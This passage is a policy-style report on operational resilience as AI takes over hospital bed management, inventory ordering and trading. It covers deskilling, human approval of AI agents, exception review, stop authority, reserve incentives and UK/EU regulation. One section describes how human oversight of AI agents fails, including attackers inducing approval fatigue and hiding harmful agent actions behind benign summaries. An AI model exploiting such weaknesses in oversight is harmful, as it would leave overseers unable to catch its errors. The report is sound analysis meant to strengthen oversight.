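The most direct recent evidence on lost skill comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who regularly used AI performed without it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres began routinely using AI in late 2021 to help find growths, according to Reiss in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*. The researchers compared 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before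 and the three months after that change.

Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.4% after it, a drop of six percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, reported by HMP Global Learning Network, ran from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the true drop could be much smaller or larger than the estimate. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex.

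The study was observational, so something else that changed at the centres could explain part of the drop. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill built up over years. They may instead have become less watchful because they were used to a machine highlighting growths, which would still matter in an outage but might be easier to reverse. A study by Okumura and colleagues offers contrary evidence, and the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes it as a reassuring sign that doctors learn from using AI.

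These results apply only loosely to bed managers and stock planners. Colonoscopy depends on spotting small shapes in a moving picture, while a bed manager weighs patients' needs and negotiates with wards. A doctor using AI still performs the whole procedure, but a bed manager who only approves suggestions stops practising most of the job and so could lose more skill. On the other hand, a bed manager learns of a mistake within hours, when a patient has nowhere to go, while a doctor may not learn of a missed growth for years. The Polish study is a good reason to test operational staff without their software, but it doesn't show how much worse they would do.

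### When there is no time to intervene

A hospital that admits 30 emergency patients a day receives one every 48 minutes on average, which gives a bed manager time to phone a ward and question the system's suggestion. During the flash crash of 2010, high-frequency traders exchanged thousands of contracts within seconds, too fast for anyone to judge each trade.

Bainbridge's rule for industrial plants depends on how fast a failure develops. If people have several minutes to work out what is happening, they can shut the plant down themselves. If they have less time, they can rely on responses they have practised until they no longer have to think about them. If the failure takes only a few seconds, the plant needs an automatic system to respond. If engineers can't build a reliable one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

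In a fast market, people have to use their judgement in advance, by setting limits. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca's *Believing in Analytics* describes pricing software that tracked competitors' prices and listed thousands of products at £0.01. Some small sellers lost up to £100,000. A rule against selling below half of what the seller had paid would have blocked those prices without anyone watching. It would also have blocked clearance sales below that limit, so the seller would need a way to lift it for particular products.

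A limit set in advance can't take account of later news, so it works best for quantities whose acceptable range rarely depends on news, such as the size of a trading position or the number of orders a program may send in a second. The limit must also be able to stop orders by itself, which Knight's couldn't do. Some systems can use both a preset limit and human judgment. A hospital's software could hold back the last five beds, while a bed manager who knows that three patients are about to leave could release two of them.

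### Approving every action

Companies that use AI agents often have a person check them at short intervals. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites Pan and colleagues' survey of 86 systems in use, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Baek and colleagues' experiment supports this approach when there are few decisions and each one matters. But at ECCO, spending 30 seconds on each order would take 83 hours a day, the work of more than ten full-time staff. Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor, doubts that a person can approve every action an agent takes.

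Fatigue weakens human approval long before the workload becomes impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both identify approval fatigue as a core weakness. Users get so many requests that they start to approve them without reading. Google DeepMind expects attackers to cause this fatigue on purpose, or to hide harmful actions behind harmless-looking summaries. Mitchell and colleagues warn that careless approvals could teach later systems to repeat the mistakes, because developers often train AI on people's feedback.

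A better display may not be enough to make human oversight more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, people worked with the agent to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

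People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a similar result from 36 people supervising a coding agent. They were confident but missed hidden faults because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence of a particular fault. A bed manager might confirm that every patient has a bed without asking whether the list of empty beds is current. These studies are small and concern web and programming tasks, but they suggest that a person's approval is weak evidence that a decision is right.

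### Reviewing only the exceptions

The alternative is to send people only the decisions that look risky. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a reviewer's attention as a limited budget that each request partly uses up. In the model, sending more decisions to a person helps at first and then starts to do harm. Suppose the 50 riskiest orders contain 60% of the errors, and a fresh reviewer catches 90% of those. The review then stops 54% of all errors. If the software instead sends 500 orders containing 95% of the errors, and the tired reviewer catches only 40% of those, the review stops 38%. The model's result still needs testing with people.

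How much human review an AI system needs can depend on more than its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that two AI systems differed by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy without help, but to reach 76% reliability, one needed a person to review 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%. A plausible explanation is that the second system was better at identifying the cases it was likely to get wrong. With 10,000 orders a day, the difference would be 960 reviews a day, so a buyer should ask about review effort as well as accuracy.

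Exception handling is weakest when the software is wrong but its confidence is high. If the records wrongly list an order as on its way, the software may never flag it for review. Reviewing a random sample of all orders can catch some of these errors. If 3% of orders contain an error, a sample of 100 has a 95% chance of including at least one. The reviewer still has to recognise the error, which is easier if they decide what they would have ordered before seeing the software's answer.

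### The authority to stop

Some problems are too widespread to correct one decision at a time. Southwest recovered only after it cut most of its flights for three days, and Knight's losses grew because its software kept trading while staff looked for the fault. These cases support giving someone on duty the authority to stop the system without asking permission, but the only evidence for doing so comes from cases like these, since none of the experiments tested it.

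People may hesitate to override an AI system. Everyone can see the business lost when an operator stops a trading program for ten minutes and nothing turns out to be wrong, but if the stop prevents a disaster, nobody can be sure there would have been one. Managers can make the decision easier by writing down in advance which signs justify a stop and by not punishing people who act on those signs and turn out to be mistaken. They also need a fallback ready for when the system is stopped.

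### Leaving some decisions to local staff

Organisations can also leave some decisions to local staff. *Decentralized Decision-Making in Retail Chains* (2023) studied LCBO, the Ontario liquor retailer, where store managers control stock. Using a model fitted to the company's data, it estimated that central control would raise annual profit by only 2%, though LCBO didn't try the change. Managers had up-to-date knowledge of local conditions, but their skill varied widely, so the study recommends leaving decisions to the most skilled managers and using a central system elsewhere.

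Local knowledge is less helpful when every site depends on the same scarce supply. Suppose ten clinics each need 100 cartons of medicine and the central warehouse has 1,000. If three clinic managers hear rumours of a shortage and order 200 each, the other seven clinics are left with about 57 each. Each of the three managers made a sensible choice for their own patients, but together they caused the shortage they feared. A central limit on each clinic's total order would prevent this while still letting managers choose which products to order and on which days.

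Hospitals face the same problem when wards hide beds. A ward could instead have the right to hold one bed openly for a few hours if it recorded a reason, and the central team could release the bed in an emergency. This might also ease the kind of tension that arose between front-line staff and the command centre at Bradford.

Letting local staff make some decisions also gives them regular practice. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or use a simulator if that isn't possible. Mitchell and colleagues recommend routines that preserve skill and rotating reviewers before they tire, but their position paper doesn't test these measures. If a retailer let people place a random tenth of its orders, and their decisions cost as much as the car-parts merchants' overrides did, it would lose about 0.6% of its profit. In return, its staff would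 place real orders every week, and it could continually compare their results with the software's.

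## Who has a reason to pay for resilience, and what do the rules require?

Letting staff place a tenth of a retailer's orders slightly reduces profit every year and helps mainly in a crisis. Most buffers and fallback modes have the same drawback. Whether a firm will pay for them depends on what its rivals do and how much of the damage from a crisis it would bear itself.

### Why a firm may hold too little reserve

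Suppose two warehouses compete to supply medicine to the same clinics. Each earns $100,000 a year before paying for a reserve or a disruption. A reserve costs $30,000 a year. Without one, a warehouse has a 5% chance each year of a closure that does $1.2 million of damage, an average of $60,000 a year. Of that $60,000, the warehouse bears $40,000 and the clinics and their patients bear $20,000. If only one warehouse cuts its reserve, it can lower its prices and take business worth $15,000 a year from the other.

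The table shows average yearly profit in thousands of dollars, with the first warehouse's profit given first.

| | Second keeps its reserve | Second cuts its reserve |
|---|---|---|
| First keeps its reserve | 70, 70 | 55, 75 |
| First cuts its reserve | 75, 55 | 60, 60 |

The first warehouse earns $5,000 more by cutting its reserve, whatever the second does. The second faces the same choice, so both cut, and each earns $60,000 instead of $70,000. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A warehouse without a competitor would keep its reserve, because the reserve costs $30,000 and the warehouse would lose $40,000 without it.

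The clinics' $20,000 is an externality, a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision. It doesn't appear in the warehouse's accounts, so an optimiser that minimises the warehouse's own costs doesn't count it. These losses can be large. Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016) found that when a natural disaster hit a supplier, its customers lost substantial output too, especially if the supplier made something hard to replace (*Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*).

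Managers may not even count the warehouse's own share of the loss, because the saving appears in this year's results and a manager who stays five years has a 77% chance of leaving before any closure happens.

Companies that expect a rescue have even less reason to pay for resilience. If the government would cover half of a warehouse's losses, cutting the reserve would cost it only $20,000 a year on average. Both warehouses would then earn $80,000 by cutting, so they would no longer gain even from an agreement to keep their reserves. During the pandemic, the US government gave airlines tens of billions of dollars to keep paying their staff. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the government protected all the depositors but not the shareholders. That gives depositors less reason to check a bank's reserves, but shareholders can still lose their investment.

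### When customers, insurers and lenders reward resilience

Clinics might prefer a reliable supplier. If they moved business worth more than $5,000 a year from a warehouse without a reserve to one with a reserve, each warehouse would do better to keep its reserve, whatever the other did. With the government rescue, clinics would have to move more than $25,000 a year.

Investors seem to punish companies for disruptions. Hendricks and Singhal (2005) examined 827 supply-chain disruptions announced by listed companies. From a year before the announcement to two years after it, the companies' shares did nearly 40% worse than comparable investments. Much of the fall came before the announcement, so some of these companies were probably in trouble already. Hendricks, Singhal and Zhang (2009) studied 307 disruptions and found that share prices fell less at companies with more slack in their supply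 chains. This is better evidence that investors value slack once a disruption has happened, but it doesn't show that they would accept lower profits for it in calm years.

Companies also respond to their own losses, as Southwest Airlines did when it invested in its operations after the failure of 2022.

Customers can reward a firm for holding reserves only if they know about them. A clinic can compare two warehouses' prices, but it can't see how long each would last without its supplier. Large customers have more power to find out, as Ford did when it asked suppliers about their recovery times. Cyber insurers often ask about backups and recovery plans before they offer cover. But insurance also pays part of the loss, so it strengthens the incentive to prepare only if better-prepared firms pay lower premiums or if cover depends on taking precautions. Lenders commonly require a borrower to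 keep a minimum amount of cash, which protects the loan and may help the firm survive a crisis but doesn't ensure that it has medicine in stock.

### How performance targets steer the software

A firm that wants to keep a reserve can still lose it by choosing the wrong target. Suppose a hospital has 100 beds, and on an ordinary day enough patients leave to make room for the emergency patients who arrive. On ten separate days a year, ten extra emergency patients arrive. If managers tell the bed software to aim for 97% occupancy, it admits planned patients until three beds are left, which is seven too few on those ten days. The software would keep ten beds free if managers instead told it to find a bed for every emergency patient on the ten busiest days.

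The hospital with the occupancy target treats more planned patients, but on each busy day seven of the 40 emergency patients have no bed. Only 70 of about 11,000 emergency patients a year go without a bed, so the hospital could report that it found one for 99.4% of them over the year, even though the figure on busy days is 82.5%. Managers therefore need to measure service under stress separately, using a simulation or a drill in a year without a surge.

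Service targets can change what hospitals do. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018) studied England's target of treating emergency patients within four hours. They estimated that the target cut affected patients' waits by 19 minutes and their mortality by 14%. Doctors also admitted more patients, which takes up beds. Software might similarly meet a waiting-time target by filling spare beds that no target requires it to keep free.

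### What the law requires

Financial firms have the most detailed rules on resilience. The EU's AI Act also applies outside finance, but only to certain uses of AI.

| Rule | Whom it covers | Buffers | Fallback modes | Human override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK impact tolerances | Banks, insurers, exchanges, payment firms and some others | Only if a firm needs one to meet its tolerance | Yes, in effect | No |
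| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | Most kinds of EU financial firm, and critical technology providers | Spare computing capacity | Yes | No |
| UK critical third parties regime | Nine suppliers to finance | No set amount | Recovery of critical services | No |
| EU AI Act's oversight duty | Makers and users of high-risk AI | No | No, though a separate duty on robustness mentions backups | Yes, from December 2027 |

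**Impact tolerances.** British financial firms must identify their important business services, those whose disruption could seriously harm customers or the financial system. For each service, they must set an impact tolerance, the most disruption that would be acceptable, including a maximum length of time. Since March 2025, the rules have required firms to be able to stay within these limits in severe but plausible scenarios. Suppose a bank sets a one-day limit on disruption to payments, and its AI cash manager would take three days to repair. The bank needs another way to send payments by the end of the first day, but it may choose between a second system and a manual process.

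This gives firms a strong reason to build fallbacks. But firms set their own tolerances, and a time limit works best when a service has visibly stopped. If the AI cash manager keeps sending payments but holds too little cash after conditions change, the time limit may never start running.

A separate rule, the international liquidity coverage ratio, requires banks to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to cover 30 days of withdrawals under stress. Regulators allow banks to use this buffer in a crisis. Its required size depends on assumptions about how fast customers would withdraw their money.

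The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, is more specific about technology than the British rules. All but the smallest firms must keep spare computing capacity and test their continuity plans at least once a year. If they restore backup data on their own systems, they must use systems separate from the ones that failed. Firms also need a plan for leaving any technology provider that supports a critical function.

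DORA also lets EU regulators supervise important technology providers directly. They designated 19 for this supervision in November 2025, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025). One criterion was how easily financial firms could replace the provider, as HSF Kramer's *European Supervisory Authorities reveal first CTPPs under DORA* explains.

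DORA doesn't give staff a right to override a trading algorithm, but older EU rules on algorithmic trading require each firm to be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once. The Bank of England is exploring kill switches that would cover the whole market.

A bank that pays for a second cloud provider bears the whole cost, but other banks and their customers share the benefit if it keeps payments moving. The UK addresses this by regulating the shared supplier. The Treasury designates a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the financial system, and three regulators oversee the services that financial firms depend on. The supplier must manage risks to those services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026).

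The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered the British or European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Form3, which provides payment technology, already runs its services on several cloud providers at once. BlackRock supplies other investors with Aladdin, its investment management software. The regime can help keep such software running, but it doesn't address the risk that many investors who rely on the same software will sell at the same time.

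None of the nine is mainly a developer of AI models, although Microsoft and Google also supply AI. This could matter because outside suppliers provide AI for 53% of the systems that matter most to British financial firms (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). The Treasury could designate an AI company later. The Bank of England also expects resilience from important technology providers that aren't on the list, according to the industry's trade body, UK Finance (2026). Financial firms remain responsible for managing their own suppliers, so they still need a fallback even if a supplier is designated.

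The regulators are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of overseeing cloud providers (Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026)).

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including those that triage emergency patients, assess people's credit, or run safety functions in road traffic or the supply of water and power. Ordinary inventory ordering and share trading aren't on the list. Hospital bed software might be if it ranks emergency patients by urgency, but software that only forecasts total admissions probably isn't.

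Developers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, reject or reverse their output and stop them. Organisations that use the systems must assign this oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. The Act doesn't guarantee that those people will have enough time, or that they will keep practising the work they may have to take over.

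These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as some medical devices, it postponed them from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

### The "wait-and-see" dispute

In its January 2026 report, *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused British regulators of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI in finance. It asked the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks caused by AI. It also asked the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of the year. The Treasury had held that power for more than a year without using it.

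The Bank rejected the description. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) pointed to the Bank's guidance on managing models, its survey of firms and its simulations of herding by AI traders. She agreed that stress tests were valuable and wrote that the Bank was adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests. She explained that the Bank hadn't gone further because firms did not yet seem to be using advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system, though this could change rapidly.

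The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, replied that the Bank was "grasping the nettle to some extent" but that she was perplexed by the Treasury's apparent inertia (Bruce, 2026, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*). At that point the Treasury had promised only to make its first decisions during the year.

By December the committee had much of what it wanted on cloud providers, but not on companies that mainly develop AI models. The Bank has announced that its 2027 test of cyber and operational resilience will include a scenario involving the most advanced AI models. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports a survey in which 88% of responding firms expected such models' cyber abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. In October the industry had rehearsed the loss of a global cloud provider.

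These exercises test whether firms can restore their services. The committee had asked about market shocks, and it is less certain that the Bank will test those. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reports that AI is one option for the Bank's next exercise covering the whole financial system, but that the Bank had not decided in October. The Bank was doing more than waiting, but it has yet to commit to a test that would show whether AI traders would all sell together.

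### Hospitals and logistics

Hospitals have no close equivalent of a bank's compulsory reserve. In its planning guidance for 2023/24, NHS England asked hospitals to bring adult bed occupancy down to 92% or below, but this was a management target, and it was a single figure even though small units need a larger share of empty beds than big ones. In the United States, hospitals that treat Medicare patients must have emergency plans and test them, but they don't have to keep any beds free. Many states even require hospitals to get permission before adding certain kinds of capacity.

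The way hospitals are paid also often discourages spare beds. If an insurer pays for each patient treated, an empty bed earns nothing. Maryland instead gives each hospital a budget for the year, so an empty bed doesn't reduce its income. The hospital may still save money by closing that bed, so the budget would have to cover the cost of keeping it ready.

In logistics, most companies can hold as little stock as they like. Governments make exceptions for a few essential goods. EU countries must keep emergency oil stocks, and Finland requires drug manufacturers and importers to store several months' supply of certain medicines. The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity requires many hospitals, transport companies and food distributors to have backups and continuity plans for their computer systems, but it doesn't require spare beds, lorries or food.

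These reserves work like a hard minimum in an optimiser. Because everyone must hold them, no rival can gain by cutting its reserve. In the warehouse example, a compulsory reserve would raise each warehouse's average profit from $60,000 to $70,000 and spare the clinics their losses. The regulator would still have to choose the size of the reserve without knowing exactly which failures will occur. The case for a compulsory reserve is much weaker for most goods. If a shop runs out of shoes, it bears most of the loss, and its customers can usually buy a pair elsewhere.
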